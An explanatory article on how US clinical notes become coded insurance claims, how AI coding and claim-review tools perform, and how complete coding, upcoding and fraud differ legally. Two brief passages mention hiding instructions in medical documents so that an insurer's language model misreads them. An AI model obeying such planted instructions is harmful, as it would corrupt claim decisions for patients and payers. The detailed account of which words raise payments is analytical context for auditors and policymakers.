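# Adversarial manipulation of automated clinical coding and insurance claims review

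## How a clinical note becomes a payment

Clinical coding translates a medical record into standard codes for diagnoses and treatments. In the United States, those codes also determine most medical bills. A provider (a hospital, clinic or clinician) sends a claim, made up mostly of codes, to a payer. The payer may be a private insurer, an employer's health plan or a public programme such as Medicare, which covers people aged 65 and over and some younger disabled people. The payer then decides whether to pay, reduce or deny the claim, a step called adjudication.

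Providers now use software to draft notes and propose codes, and payers use it to check claims and to approve, cut or refuse them. Someone could manipulate these systems by rewording a note so that a coding model picks a higher-paying code, or by hiding an instruction in a document that an insurer's language model will process. Ordinary pressures on coding are much more common and often harder to judge. A doctor may write a fuller note because the old ones left things out, or a clinic may bill for a condition that the patient never had. The same payment rules apply in all these cases, and a single word can change a payment by thousands of dollars.

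### One stay, from note to audit

For example, a patient on Original Medicare, the version of Medicare in which the government pays providers directly, might enter hospital for keyhole surgery to remove part of the sigmoid colon. The surgeon writes an operative note. Over the next few days, doctors and nurses add progress notes, laboratory results come in, and a doctor writes a discharge summary. Some of the text may come from an ambient scribe, software the provider uses to listen to a conversation and draft a note for the clinician to check and sign.

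Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues (2026), in *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability*, describe such tools as increasing the volume and specificity of what a chart contains. They study claims paid by Blue Cross and Blue Shield insurers, so they write from the payer's perspective. They cite an autumn 2024 survey of 43 non-profit hospital respondents, in which 60% were testing or had fully deployed ambient listening and 45% were testing or had fully deployed autonomous coding.

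After discharge, a hospital coder reads the chart and assigns ICD-10 codes, one set for diagnoses and another for procedures. The coder names a principal diagnosis, the condition found to be the main reason for the admission. Other conditions go on the claim as secondary diagnoses if they affected care, for instance by requiring treatment, tests or closer monitoring.

Coders may not diagnose. If a patient's hemoglobin drops after surgery and no clinician has documented a diagnosis for it, the coder cannot add one. Instead, a documentation specialist employed by the hospital sends the surgeon a query. Coding software now does part of the search for missing diagnoses by scanning notes, laboratory results and problem lists and proposing additions.

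The hospital then runs the codes through a grouper, a program that sorts each stay into one diagnosis-related group, or DRG. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, publishes the grouper's logic. According to CMS's *2027 errata ICD-10 MS-DRGs version 44*, the group depends on the principal diagnosis, any secondary diagnoses that count as complications, the procedures, and the patient's age, sex and discharge status. The grouper receives these codes and patient details but not the clinical note. Medicare's groups are called MS-DRGs, for "Medicare Severity", and there are 768 of them in fiscal year 2027, according to HFMA's *FY 2027 Final IPPS MS-DRG Rate Comparison to FY 2026 Rates*, a spreadsheet from an association of healthcare finance managers.

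The billing office then sends the claim, usually after the hospital's software has checked it for errors that would get it rejected. The surgeon bills separately for the operation, using a CPT code (the US codes for professional services). An extra diagnosis on the hospital's claim does not raise the surgeon's fee, so the surgeon often has no direct stake in the hospital's payment, even though it depends on the surgeon's notes. This is one reason hospitals employ people to prompt surgeons about their wording.

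A Medicare claims contractor first checks that the codes are valid and compatible with each other. For example, according to a codebook from the vendor RapidClaims, Medicare's code editor rejects anemia due to cancer as a principal diagnosis because the code describes a manifestation of another disease. If the claim passes, the contractor's system calculates the price and pays.

Private payers often add their own steps. They may require prior authorization for the operation, ask for the chart before paying, or remove a secondary diagnosis and pay for a cheaper DRG, which is a form of downcoding. A payer cannot establish from the codes alone whether the patient had the condition. It needs the chart, which nobody on the payer's side opens for most claims. An auditor may review the chart long after payment, and the payer can then demand money back. The hospital can appeal.

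### What a higher code is worth, and to whom

For an office visit, the clinician picks an evaluation and management (E/M) level, usually based on either the total time spent that day or the complexity of the medical decisions. Complexity depends on the problems the clinician dealt with, the data reviewed, and the risk of the treatment. Two of these three must reach a given level for the visit to qualify for it.

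Each visit level carries a number of relative value units (RVUs), which measure the clinician's work, the running costs of the practice and the cost of malpractice insurance. Medicare adjusts the units for local prices, adds them up and multiplies the total by a dollar amount called the conversion factor. In a hypothetical example, at $30 a unit, a visit worth 3 units pays $90 and a visit one level up, worth 4 units, pays $120. The extra $30 goes to the clinician or the health system. That is a small sum, but a busy practice bills thousands of visits a year, and many hospitals tie part of their doctors' pay to the work RVUs they generate.

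Medicare pays a hospital one fixed price for a whole inpatient stay, however many tests the staff order. Extra care raises the hospital's costs but not its payment, apart from a supplement for exceptionally expensive cases, while an extra code can raise the payment. CMS splits many diagnosis-related groups (DRGs) into severity tiers. A secondary diagnosis can be a major complication or comorbidity (MCC), a complication or comorbidity (CC), or neither, and the highest-ranking one on the claim sets the tier. Commercial insurers commonly pay hospitals by DRG as well, at negotiated rates.

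Medicare Advantage puts a private plan between the government and the provider. Medicare pays the plan a monthly sum for each member and pays more for members with more serious recorded illness, which is called risk adjustment. Medicare groups the relevant diagnoses into hierarchical condition categories (HCCs). The plan is the first to gain from an added diagnosis. Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025), in *Policy brief*, point out that providers benefit only if their contracts with the plan give them a share of the extra revenue, for example through a fixed sum per patient or a bonus tied to risk scores.

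If a Medicare Advantage plan pays a hospital by DRG, a secondary diagnosis that moves the stay into a higher-paying DRG costs the plan money. A chronic illness recorded in the same chart may raise what Medicare pays the plan the following year. The plan therefore has reason to question the first kind of code and look for the second, and it can use software to do both.

Who pays also depends on the type of insurance. Dai and colleagues note that taxpayers fund the higher payments in Medicare Advantage until CMS adjusts for them, while employers and workers fund them through premiums in commercial insurance. They also point to systems outside the United States that pay by coded diagnoses or activity, such as primary care commissioning in the English NHS, though a code may shift less money there.

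### Bowel surgery with and without anemia

The colon operation falls under DRGs 329 to 331, which cover major procedures on the small and large bowel. Suppose the patient lost a fair amount of blood in surgery and the surgeon wrote "acute blood loss anemia" in the chart. The code for that diagnosis is D62, acute posthemorrhagic anemia, which CMS lists as a CC in the 2026 edition of its definitions manual.

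Medicare calculates the price by multiplying the DRG's relative weight by a national base rate. The weight is an estimate of how much hospital care the group uses compared with other groups. The base rate for fiscal year 2026 (October 2025 to September 2026) was $7,276.76, made up of $6,752.61 for operating costs and $524.15 for capital, according to a summary by the state hospital association WHA, *Inpatient PPS Rule Brief FFY 2027 Proposed Rule* (2026). The weights and lengths of stay below are the final ones for the same year, from Kentucky Medicaid's *Inpatient Hospital* pricing sheet.

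| MS-DRG | Secondary diagnoses | Weight | Typical stay (geometric mean, days) | Base payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 331 | No CC or MCC | 1.6829 | 2.7 | $12,246 |
| 330 | At least one CC | 2.3972 | 4.8 | $17,444 |
| 329 | At least one MCC | 4.5965 | 9.4 | $33,448 |

With no other complication on the claim, the stay falls into DRG 331. Adding code D62 moves it to DRG 330 and raises the payment by $5,198, or 42%. Actual payments vary by hospital because Medicare also adjusts for local wages, teaching, the share of low-income patients and performance on quality programmes.

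The higher tier is justified because patients in DRG 330 typically stay about two days longer than those in 331, and a hospital that treats many sick patients would lose money on a flat price. But the payment reflects the average patient in the tier, so a patient whose blood count dipped and who went home on the third day after two extra blood tests brings in the same $5,198 as one who needed a transfusion and a week in bed. If the anemia was real and the staff monitored it, the code is legitimate in both cases.

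D62 also adds nothing to the payment on many claims. A patient who already has another CC is in DRG 330 without it, and a patient with an MCC is in 329. Some principal diagnoses also cancel the effect of a CC or MCC code, generally because the two conditions are too closely related to count twice. CMS's *ICD-10-CM/PCS MS-DRG v44.0 Definitions Manual* (2026) lists these diagnoses, and its list for D62 has 111 entries.

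These figures change every October. Fiscal year 2027 began on 1 October 2026 with new weights and rates. CMS's *FY 2027 IPPS Final Rule Home Page* (2026) provides them, along with a correction notice of 29 September. The price of a stay that ends today is therefore somewhat different, though the multiplication is the same. For example, the final rule as first published raised the capital rate 3% to $540.03, according to a summary from another hospital association, MHA's *CMS Releases FY 2027 Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System Final Rule*.

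The severity lists also change. Norwood's *CC/MCC changes in 2027 IPPS final rule* reports that the agency removed CC status from the codes for homelessness and inadequate housing for 2027. A hospital can therefore be paid less for a homeless patient than it was in September, even if the chart reads the same. How much D62 adds to a payment also depends on the list in force on the day of discharge.

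### One added diagnosis in Medicare Advantage

For a Medicare Advantage member, CMS multiplies a base payment for a person of average risk by the member's risk score, which is the sum of a factor for age and sex and a factor for each HCC on record. The factors depend on the version of the risk-adjustment model and on the member's circumstances.

If the base payment is $1,000 a month and a member's risk score is 0.80, the plan receives $800 a month. During the year a doctor records heart failure for the first time, and its category adds 0.20 to the score. The score rises to 1.00 and the monthly payment to $1,000, so the plan receives $2,400 more over a year. CMS then applies a coding intensity adjustment, a cut to all scores meant to offset the additional diagnoses that plans record compared with Original Medicare. If the cut is 6%, the monthly payments are $752 before the diagnosis and $940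 after it, and the diagnosis still adds $2,256 a year.

Because the cut is the same for every plan, it lowers Medicare's total payments but still rewards plans for finding more diagnoses than their competitors. Plans that code sparingly also take the cut, even though they did not gain from extra diagnoses.

Repeating a code in the same year does not raise a patient's risk score. Within a family of related conditions only the most severe category counts, so adding a milder heart diagnosis may not change the score. Diagnoses from one calendar year set the payment for the next, and they must be recorded again each year to keep counting, so plans review old charts and send clinicians to members' homes. Dai and colleagues report evidence that both practices raise risk scores and payments.

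### Where a small change moves the money

Several of the details that most affect payment are single words in the note. D62 requires acute blood loss. According to the code reference page *Acute posthemorrhagic anemia*, which draws on CMS's 2026 code list, "blood loss anemia" with no further detail belongs under D50.0, which is not a CC. On the bowel claim above, leaving out "acute" costs the hospital $5,198.

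The gap is wider for malnutrition, which is common among patients who need bowel surgery. In the same 2026 manual, CMS counts mild, moderate and unspecified protein-calorie malnutrition as CCs and the severe form as an MCC. Changing "moderate" to "severe" moves the stay from DRG 330 to 329 and adds about $16,000. Clinicians distinguish the two grades by criteria such as weight loss and muscle wasting, and they can disagree in borderline cases.

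Procedure codes have seven characters, and the fifth records how the surgeon reached the organ. In the 2027 grouper, CMS assigns the code for keyhole removal of part of the sigmoid colon to DRGs 329 to 331 when the principal diagnosis is a digestive disease. If the fifth character is changed from 4 to 7, for an approach through a natural opening, the stay goes to the group for anal and stomal procedures. For a patient with a CC, the difference in payment is about $7,900 at 2026 weights. The keyhole code also leads to other DRGs if the principal diagnosis is a lymphoma, for example, so the choice of principal diagnosis can matter as much as the list of complications.

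Discharge status is a two-digit code for where the patient went after leaving the hospital, and it attracts less attention than the diagnoses. Medicare reduces the payment for certain DRGs, including these three, when a patient leaves well before the typical stay is over and continues care in a nursing facility or with home nursing. Suppose the patient leaves after three days and soon begins home nursing. Three days is longer than the typical stay in DRG 331, so the hospital receives the full $12,246. It is well short of the typical stay in DRG 330, so the payment drops from $17,444 to about $14,500. Adding D62 then raises the payment by roughly $2,300, less than half of the increase if the patient had gone home without nursing.

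In office care, payment can depend on text that supports a higher visit level. A sentence showing that the doctor managed a prescription drug can establish moderate risk, one of the two elements that a level 4 visit needs. In Medicare Advantage, payment often depends on whether the note describes a diagnosis as past or current. A coder may treat "history of heart failure" as a past condition, which adds nothing to the risk score, while "heart failure, stable on medication" describes a current condition and counts toward the score.

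Payers can use the same coding rules to reduce a payment. If a reviewer decides that the chart does not support D62, the stay moves from DRG 330 back to 331, and the payer keeps the $5,198.

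## How software assigns codes and reviews claims

Hospital coding software starts from the text of the notes, while most of the software insurers use to check claims starts from the codes. This matters for manipulation because the wording of a note can directly mislead only a program that processes the note.

### Coding as a prediction task

Automatic coding software takes a note or a whole chart and outputs a list of codes. The task is hard mainly because there are so many possible answers. Yuan, Shing and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Reliable Clinical Coding with Language Models*, count about 72,000 billable diagnosis codes, from which a coder chooses up to 12 for a note. The codes form a tree that becomes more specific at each level. For example, M62 covers a range of muscle disorders, M62.83 muscle spasm, and M62.830 muscle spasm of the back. Only the codes at the tips of the branches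 are valid on a claim.

Human coders look up a term in an alphabetical index, check the code in the tree, and apply official guidelines that run to 115 pages. *Code Like Humans* (Motzfeldt, Edin and colleagues, 2025) cites an average of about 30 minutes per inpatient case, which explains much of the interest in automation.

Researchers score coding software against codes that human coders assigned. Precision is the share of the software's codes that are correct. Recall is the share of the correct codes that the software found. F1 combines the two and is high only when both are high.

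Suppose the chart from the bowel operation supports 8 codes, and the software proposes 10, of which 6 are right. Precision is 6/10, or 0.60, and recall is 6/8, or 0.75. F1 is 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 ÷ (0.60 + 0.75), or 0.67.

F1 gives every code the same weight, but some codes affect payment much more than others. If one of the two missed codes is D62, the hospital may lose $5,198. If it is for a long-healed knee injury, the hospital probably loses nothing, yet F1 is 0.67 in both cases. If one of the four wrong codes is for severe malnutrition, the hospital could receive $16,000 or more that it is not owed. A coding system's F1 is therefore a poor guide to how much its errors change payment, or whether they raise or lower it.

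### Networks trained on discharge summaries

Before language models, most research used neural networks trained on MIMIC, a collection of de-identified records from a Boston hospital. Each network takes a discharge summary and produces a probability for each code it covers. It uses label-wise attention, which learns which words in the note to weigh most heavily for each code. The software then proposes every code whose probability passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold raises recall and reduces precision, so whoever sets it influences how many codes reach the claim.

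The best-known network of this kind, PLM-ICD, dates from 2022 and builds on a smaller language network already trained on biomedical text. It processes 512 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time. A MIMIC note can run to 8,500 tokens, so the software splits the note and combines the results. PLM-ICD can propose only codes that appeared in its training data. MIMIC contains roughly a tenth of the ICD-10 diagnosis codes, and many studies tested only the 50 most common.

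Motzfeldt and colleagues tested PLM-ICD on MDACE, a set of MIMIC charts in which annotators marked the passage that supports each code. Its F1 was 0.48 when pooled across all codes, which gives common diagnoses more weight, and 0.25 when averaged over codes so that rare ones counted equally. It produced a fully correct list of codes for only 2% of charts. These charts came from the same intensive care setting as its training data, which helped its scores. On the outpatient notes that Yuan and colleagues collected, its F1 was 0.25 even when pooled, so a clinic that buys a network trained on another institution's hospital records should not expect the published score.

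### Language models that look codes up

A general language model can write any code, including rare codes and codes that do not exist. *Large Language Models Are Poor Medical Coders* (Soroush et al., 2024) tested how well such models supply medical codes. The models could describe a disease well and still give the wrong code for it.

*Closing Ambient Clinical Documentation Gaps with Automated Provider Queries* (2026) separates identifying a diagnosis from writing its code. The researchers let a coding model question a simulated source that had the correct diagnoses and their official descriptions, but they removed the codes from its replies. Even with unlimited questions, the model reached an F1 of only 0.44 on one set of synthetic notes, largely because it still had to write the codes itself. A system that looked up the codes in an index of descriptions did better on those notes. The model's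 errors were often close, such as M54.50 for low back pain where the answer key had M54.5. The answer key's code was out of date, since the United States replaced M54.5 with M54.50 and two other codes in October 2021.

Kwan replied to the 2024 finding that year with *Large Language Models Are Good Medical Coders, If Provided with Tools*. Kwan's system searches code descriptions for candidate codes, then has a model rank them. According to *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026), the system's input restrictions make it unsuitable for real clinical notes.

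Later systems add steps before and after the search. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *KREL*, use GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, in the following sequence:

1. The model goes through the note and writes a short query for each condition, keeping the passage that supports it. For example, it expands "CKD stage 3b" to "Chronic kidney disease stage 3b".
2. A search program compares each query with the code descriptions and moves down the code tree. It returns 467 candidates per note on average. These include 73% of the correct codes, but only about 1 candidate in 100 is correct.
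3. A ranking model reduces the list to 49 candidates. Recall falls to 0.62 and precision rises to 0.11.
4. GPT-4o checks the remaining candidates against the note, the supporting passages and the coding rules. One such rule is that the code for anemia in chronic kidney disease must follow the code for the kidney disease. About 10 codes survive, with a precision of 0.48 and a recall of 0.53.

Retrieval prevents the model from inventing codes, and verification removes most of the irrelevant codes retrieved. But later steps can rarely recover a correct code that retrieval misses, and here retrieval missed about a quarter of the correct codes.

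Yuan and colleagues add a check after a model assigns codes. A program adds each code's neighbours in the code hierarchy and the alphabetical index, and a model chooses among them. In one case, this changed a code for right knee pain to the correct one for the left. The check raised the F1 of a small model, Claude 3 Haiku, from 0.42 to 0.47, but a stronger model with a better prompt stayed at 0.56.

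Verification did not remove errors of judgment. The models still coded diagnoses that the doctor only suspected, which outpatient coding rules forbid, and symptoms that a recorded diagnosis already explained. In one case, a model mistook an ordinary hemoglobin result for hemoglobin A1c, a diabetes test, and added a diabetes code. Yuan and colleagues consider extra codes less harmful than missing ones because a human coder can delete them more easily. But the coder needs time to check, and a false diabetes code that stays in can raise a Medicare Advantage payment for a year.

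### Accuracy in 2025 and 2026

The scores below are for exact matches with ICD-10 diagnosis codes. One comes from *Training a Large Language Model for Medical Coding* (2026), in which researchers trained a model further on synthetic notes.

| Study | System | Test notes | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motzfeldt and colleagues | Four-step system with a 70-billion-parameter open model | MDACE hospital charts | 0.32 |
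| Chen and colleagues | GPT-4o without code lookup | MDACE hospital charts | 0.30 |
| Chen and colleagues | GPT-4o with retrieval and verification | MDACE hospital charts | 0.51 |
| Chen and colleagues | GPT-4o with retrieval and verification | 500 MIMIC-IV discharge summaries | 0.39 |
| Yuan and colleagues | Claude 3 Haiku, trained further, with verification | 120 outpatient notes | 0.58 |
| *Training a Large Language Model for Medical Coding* | Llama 3 70B, trained further | Synthetic notes | 0.70 |

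The score of 0.70 is the least informative about real charts, because the researchers trained and tested the model on synthetic notes. Before the extra training, the same model scored 0.18. The MIMIC-IV score may understate what a system can do, because MIMIC codes cover a patient's whole stay and the note may not mention everything the hospital coded. Even a perfect coder working from the note would miss some codes.

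*LearnActCoder* (2026) reports that GPT-5, a newer model, still scored only 38 to 49 out of 100 for ICD-10 codes on 500 hospital notes from MIMIC-IV. It scored 12 to 14 for CPT codes and HCPCS codes (a related US set that covers supplies and drugs, among other things). All these tests used models released in 2025 or earlier, so they probably understate what the strongest current models could do with the same lookup tools. Small models that a clinic can run on its own computers to protect privacy do worse. Hartnett, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Extract and Translate Medical Information*, found that retrieved code lists often filled such models' input space and lowered their accuracy.

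Office visits have few E/M levels to choose from, but the choice depends on judgment. Nassar, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Taming the Real-world Complexities in CPT E/M Coding with Large Language Models*, describe a system that Oracle built into its health records product. A language model grades the problems, the data and the risk separately, and further prompts check each grade against a list of common errors. The system does this three times and takes a majority vote. A fixed decision tree then applies the two-of-three rule for visit levels. The researchers report accuracy more than 36% higher than that of a commercial system but don't publish the accuracy itself.

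An in-house expert recoded 117 visits and agreed with the professional coder's level on only 52 of them. If two qualified people disagree on more than half of the visits, a "correct" level is partly just the one this expert chose, and a level that looks like manipulation may be an ordinary difference of opinion.

Motzfeldt and colleagues concluded in 2025 that no existing approach was ready to replace human coders. In August 2026, Chen and colleagues still wanted a person to check the codes before billing. In practice, the software proposes codes and a coder or clinician accepts them, so accuracy also depends on how carefully that person checks them.

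### How payers check claims

Payers use three main kinds of software, and many claims pass through more than one.

The oldest method is the fixed rule check. A program checks fields on the claim against lists and conditions written in advance, as Medicare's code editor does. Medicare also publishes pairs of procedure codes that a provider should not normally bill together for the same patient on the same day. Because the rules are explicit, the same claim always gets the same result, and a provider can learn exactly what triggers a rejection. Insurers have also long used decision trees to approve treatments, according to *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), a brief from the US health policy organisation KFF.

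Scoring models learn from past claims. An insurer might take claims it later found to be fraudulent or overpaid and describe each one by its codes, the amount billed and the provider's usual billing pattern. The model learns which combinations were associated with fraud or overpayment and gives each new claim a score. Claims that score above a threshold go to a human examiner, and the rest proceed to payment. If an insurer has few proven cases, it can use anomaly detection, which flags claims that differ from the others.

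Suppose a hospital puts D62 on 60% of its bowel operations and similar hospitals put it on 25%. A scoring model might rank its claims high for review, though the hospital might just be better at documenting anemia. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted medical coding and DRG management* (2026), a review of research on DRG payment, Ji, Huang and Wang note that such models adapt poorly to new or atypical cases. The models could therefore miss a new billing scheme and subject an unusual but honest hospital to extra scrutiny.

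Some payers downcode claims for unusually high visit levels without reviewing the patient's chart. PHTI's *Administrative AI* (2026), a report on a workshop that this US health technology institute held with insurers and hospitals, describes algorithms that find these claims and lower their levels automatically. Some insurers also compare a clinician's visit levels with those of peers who treat similar patients.

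A related kind of model uses an insurer's past decisions to predict whether the insurer would cover a claim. In *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making*, Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues (2026) warn that such a model treats past denials as correct. If an insurer wrongly refused a treatment for years, the model will predict further refusals.

Language models check medical records against an insurer's coverage policy, a task that used to require a nurse or doctor. The policy lists conditions that a patient must meet, such as having tried a cheaper drug first. The software finds passages in the record that bear on each condition and gives a reviewer a summary or a recommendation. Mello and colleagues worry that a summary can lead the reviewer toward a denial before the reviewer has seen the record. They also find little concrete evidence of how well insurers' tools work. Public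 test sets exist for coding models, but insurers' models for judging medical records usually have no published scores.

### Which tools process free text

Rule checks normally use only the coded fields of a claim: diagnoses, procedures, dates, charges and patient details. Rewording a note affects them only if it changes a code. Scoring models also work mainly on coded claims, so someone who wants to lower a score has to change the codes, the amounts or the billing pattern.

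Language models that review records process free text, including doctors' notes, letters and scanned documents. Misleading wording or hidden instructions in a document can influence their output. The same is true of the hospital's own coding software if it uses a language model. An older network like PLM-ICD is sensitive to wording but does not follow instructions.

These tools can overlap. One insurer told regulators that it already ran a fraud model on signals from the claim, the medical record or both. A language model can also supply the input to a fixed rule, for example by extracting a blood count from a scanned page for the rule to compare with a cutoff. Wording cannot affect the rule itself, but the number the model extracts can be wrong.

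### How many payers and providers use these tools

The main source on insurers is a survey by 16 states, reported in *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results* from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which US state insurance regulators work together. Of 93 insurers, 78 (84%) said they used AI or machine learning. The survey covered individual, employer-group and student policies but not Medicare Advantage. Answers were due in January 2025, so the figures are nearly two years old.

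The 84% does not mean that most insurers let a chatbot judge claims. The definition included ordinary statistical regression and covered marketing and internal operations as well as claims. It excluded fixed rules, so an insurer could deny thousands of claims automatically with a simple rule and still truthfully report no AI. The answers by area are more informative:

| Area | Already in use | Planned | No use or plans |
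|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud detection | 42 | 18 | 33 |
| Utilization, severity and quality management | 42 | 18 | 33 |
| Claims adjudication | 31 | 19 | 43 |
| Risk adjustment | 29 | 29 | 35 |
| Prior authorization | 18 | 44 | 31 |

A third of the insurers, 31 in all, used AI in adjudication. The regulators' summary, *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (Humphreys, 2025), gives 62% for the same area, which matches those 31 as a share of the 50 insurers that used or planned to use AI there.

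Insurers reported using AI to approve care far more often than to deny it. Of the 76 that sold individual policies, 52 were using, planning or exploring AI to approve prior authorizations, and 29 of those were already using it. Only 9 were using, planning or exploring it for denials, and 4 of those were already using it. One insurer explained that its model either approved a request or sent it to a person. Such a model still affects who is denied care, because the requests it does not approve get a slower and stricter review.

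In the survey, insurers also reported what share of their algorithms ran with no human intervention. Of 84 insurers, 54 reported zero and 2 reported 75%. The states had promised not to use the answers to judge compliance with the law, which gave insurers less reason to distort them, but nobody checked the answers against the insurers' systems.

Original Medicare has traditionally required little prior authorization, but CMS is now testing it for selected services in six states. In the pilot, called WISeR, technology companies use AI to help make the decisions (KFF). PHTI cites an estimate that only 40% of all prior authorization transactions are automated and that most of the rest go by phone or fax, so a model that reviews these requests often has to work from scanned pages.

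PHTI cites a survey in which every large health system that responded had adopted some AI tool for clinical documentation. Adoption could mean anything from a trial in one clinic to use across the system, and the survey did not measure adoption in small practices. Providers without such tools are more often small, rural or independent. They send their claims to the same insurers, whose software may treat a high visit level as suspicious whether an AI scribe or a doctor wrote the note.

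## Complete coding, upcoding and fraud

The same code on a claim can result from careful documentation, a stretched definition or a lie. To tell which, a reviewer needs to know what was wrong with the patient, what the staff did about it, and what the people who billed believed.

| Term | What the provider does | Example from the bowel operation |
|---|---|---|
| Complete coding | Reports every condition and service that the coding rules allow, and nothing else | The patient bled and needed a transfusion, and the surgeon recorded the anemia |
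| Aggressive coding | Takes the higher-paying option wherever the rules or the medical facts leave room for argument | The blood count dipped just below normal, staff repeated the test once, and the surgeon accepted a prompt to add the diagnosis |
| Upcoding | Bills for a more severe condition or a costlier service than the facts support | The blood count stayed normal, but a note template added the diagnosis |
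| Fraud | Submits a false claim knowingly, in the legal sense explained below | A manager learns that the template adds the diagnosis wrongly and leaves it running |

Upcoding can be accidental, and whether it is fraud depends on someone's state of mind. Aggressive coding has no separate legal status. An auditor or court that examines an aggressive code will find it either supported or unsupported.

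Economists often use "upcoding" more loosely, for any rise in codes that patients' health does not explain, because billing data rarely show intent. Much upcoding in this sense is legal. When Medicare introduced DRGs in the 1980s, it expected codes to rise because hospitals had kept poor records, according to The Fiscal Times' *Incentives Spike Fee-for-Service Health Costs* (2012).

### Care needed, care given and care billed

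*The Economics of Healthcare Fraud* (Leder-Luis and Malani, 2025) compares the care the payer deems appropriate, the care the provider gives and the care the provider bills for, and defines any mismatch among the three as fraud. For simplicity, it treats each as either low or high, where "high" means better paid, not necessarily more intensive.

| Payer deems appropriate | Provider gives | Provider bills | Category |
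|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | No fraud |
| High | High | High | No fraud |
| Low | Low | High | Upcoding |
| High | Low | High | Substandard care |
| Low | High | High | Medically unnecessary care |
| High | Low | Low | Too little care, honestly billed; rarely prosecuted |
| Low or high | High | Low | Undercoding; rarely observed |

The hospital chain Columbia/HCA upcoded by treating patients for simple pneumonia and billing for severe pneumonia. The patients received appropriate care, so the false bills only moved money from the payer to the hospital. Substandard care usually harms patients too, such as when a nursing home bills for full care but provides less. Medically unnecessary care includes expensive genetic cancer tests for people with no reason to have them, and false paperwork is usually used to justify the order.

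These categories overlap. Leder-Luis and Malani sorted 5,663 US Justice Department press releases on health care fraud from 2013 to 2023, partly with a language model, and found that about 66% of the cases of unnecessary care also involved upcoding. Some cases are also hard to classify. If a doctor bills for more hours than anyone could work in a week, some visits must have been shorter than billed. That is substandard care if the patients needed the full time, and upcoding if they did not.

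The scheme leaves out state of mind, so it counts an honest clerical error as fraud, which a court would not. It also judges appropriate care by the payer's view, so it has no category for a payer that wrongly downcodes a claim. The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) makes that complaint, accusing some insurers of automatically downcoding claims while describing the same members as sicker when the insurers' own payments depend on it.

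Payment under DRGs and risk adjustment depends partly on how ill the patient is, so for diagnosis codes it is useful to compare the condition on the claim with the condition the patient had and the attention it received.

### Four hard cases

Suppose a patient's hemoglobin falls slightly below the normal range after bowel surgery. Coding software finds the result and sends the surgeon a query, the surgeon clicks "agree", and the code for acute blood loss anemia, D62, adds $5,198 to the bill, though nobody treated the anemia. The code is defensible if the drop affected care, for instance if doctors ordered extra blood counts to follow it. If the patient had only the tests that every surgical patient gets, the diagnosis does not meet the rule for reporting secondary conditions, and the claim is upcoded even though the laboratory result is real. Intravenous fluids can also cause a small drop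 by diluting the blood, in which case the patient may have no anemia. Many charts show that staff repeated a test but not why, so a reviewer cannot tell from them whether the code was justified.

The US health department's inspector general addressed similar prompts in its *Medicare Advantage Industry Segment-Specific Compliance Program Guidance*, voluntary advice published in February 2026. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the guidance lists prompts, including those from AI tools, as potentially abusive if they lead doctors to add diagnoses that the patient did not have or that did not affect care.

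A real chronic condition that software adds after the visit is harder to classify. According to MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare payment, a plan in 2022 would have received $8,010 a year for an 80-year-old man with uncomplicated diabetes, and $11,630 if it also recorded vascular disease (*The Medicare Advantage program*, 2026). Suppose his doctor examined and treated the vascular disease in March but left it off the claim. If the plan's software finds the treatment in the visit note in November and the plan submits the code, that is complete coding.

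Now suppose that no clinician dealt with the disease that year, and the software inferred it from an old scan. The man still has the disease, so the diagnosis is true. But Medicare requires a diagnosis used for risk adjustment to come from a hospital stay, an outpatient hospital visit or a face-to-face visit with a clinician, and the record must support it, so the plan is not entitled to the extra $3,620. Asking the doctor to amend the March note solves the problem only if the doctor addressed the disease in March, not if the doctor merely agrees months later that the man probably has it.

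An ambient scribe may produce a note five times as long as the one a doctor would have typed, but an office visit qualifies for a higher level only if the extra text records something that counts toward it. If the text records that the doctor changed a blood pressure drug, which the doctor used to leave out of notes, billing the higher level is complete coding. It is upcoding if the higher level rests on conditions that came up only in small talk, or on test results that nobody reviewed. There is wide room for honest disagreement between these cases, as Oracle's test of visit levels showed.

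Undercoding is the reverse of upcoding. A doctor may bill a lower level than a visit justifies to avoid an audit, or omit a diagnosis that does not increase the payment. Leder-Luis and Malani cite AAPC, a professional body for coders, which treats deliberate undercoding as a false statement about the service, but they find that authorities rarely if ever act on it. The provider usually bears the financial loss.

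Undercoding in Original Medicare, however, raises payments to private plans. Original Medicare pays doctors mostly by procedure, so they have little reason to record every diagnosis. CMS uses their claims to estimate the cost of each condition. When a condition is missing, CMS's model attributes the cost of treating it to the patient's other recorded characteristics and overestimates their cost. A private plan that records every condition then receives inflated payments for more conditions. It can follow every rule and still receive more than the same patient would have cost in Original Medicare.

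### What the law means by "knowingly"

The False Claims Act is the main civil law against false billing of federal programmes. Under the U.S. Code (2010), anyone who knowingly submits a false claim, or causes someone else to submit one, owes three times the government's loss plus a penalty of $5,000 to $10,000 per claim. Inflation adjustments have since raised the penalty. Private people, often current or former employees, can sue on the government's behalf. State laws cover false claims to private insurers, and separate criminal laws allow prison sentences.

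The government does not have to prove that anyone set out to defraud it. "Knowingly" includes three states of mind, which the Supreme Court described in the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States ex rel. Schutte v. Supervalu Inc* (2023):

- Actual knowledge: the defendant is aware that the claim is false.
- Deliberate ignorance: the defendant is aware of a substantial risk that the claim is false and intentionally avoids checking.
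- Reckless disregard: the defendant is conscious of a substantial and unjustifiable risk that the claim is false and submits it anyway.

In that case, private plaintiffs accused two pharmacy chains of reporting their full retail prices to Medicare and Medicaid while selling many drugs at a discount. The pharmacies had to report their "usual and customary" prices. They argued that a reasonable person could have read this phrase to mean the full price, whatever the pharmacies themselves believed. The Court unanimously rejected this argument and held that the test is what the defendant believed at the time of the claim.

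Coding rules contain many similarly vague phrases. A hospital that honestly misread the guidelines has a good defence, at least until someone explains the mistake to it, but finding a plausible reading later is no defence for a hospital that thought the code was wrong when it billed.

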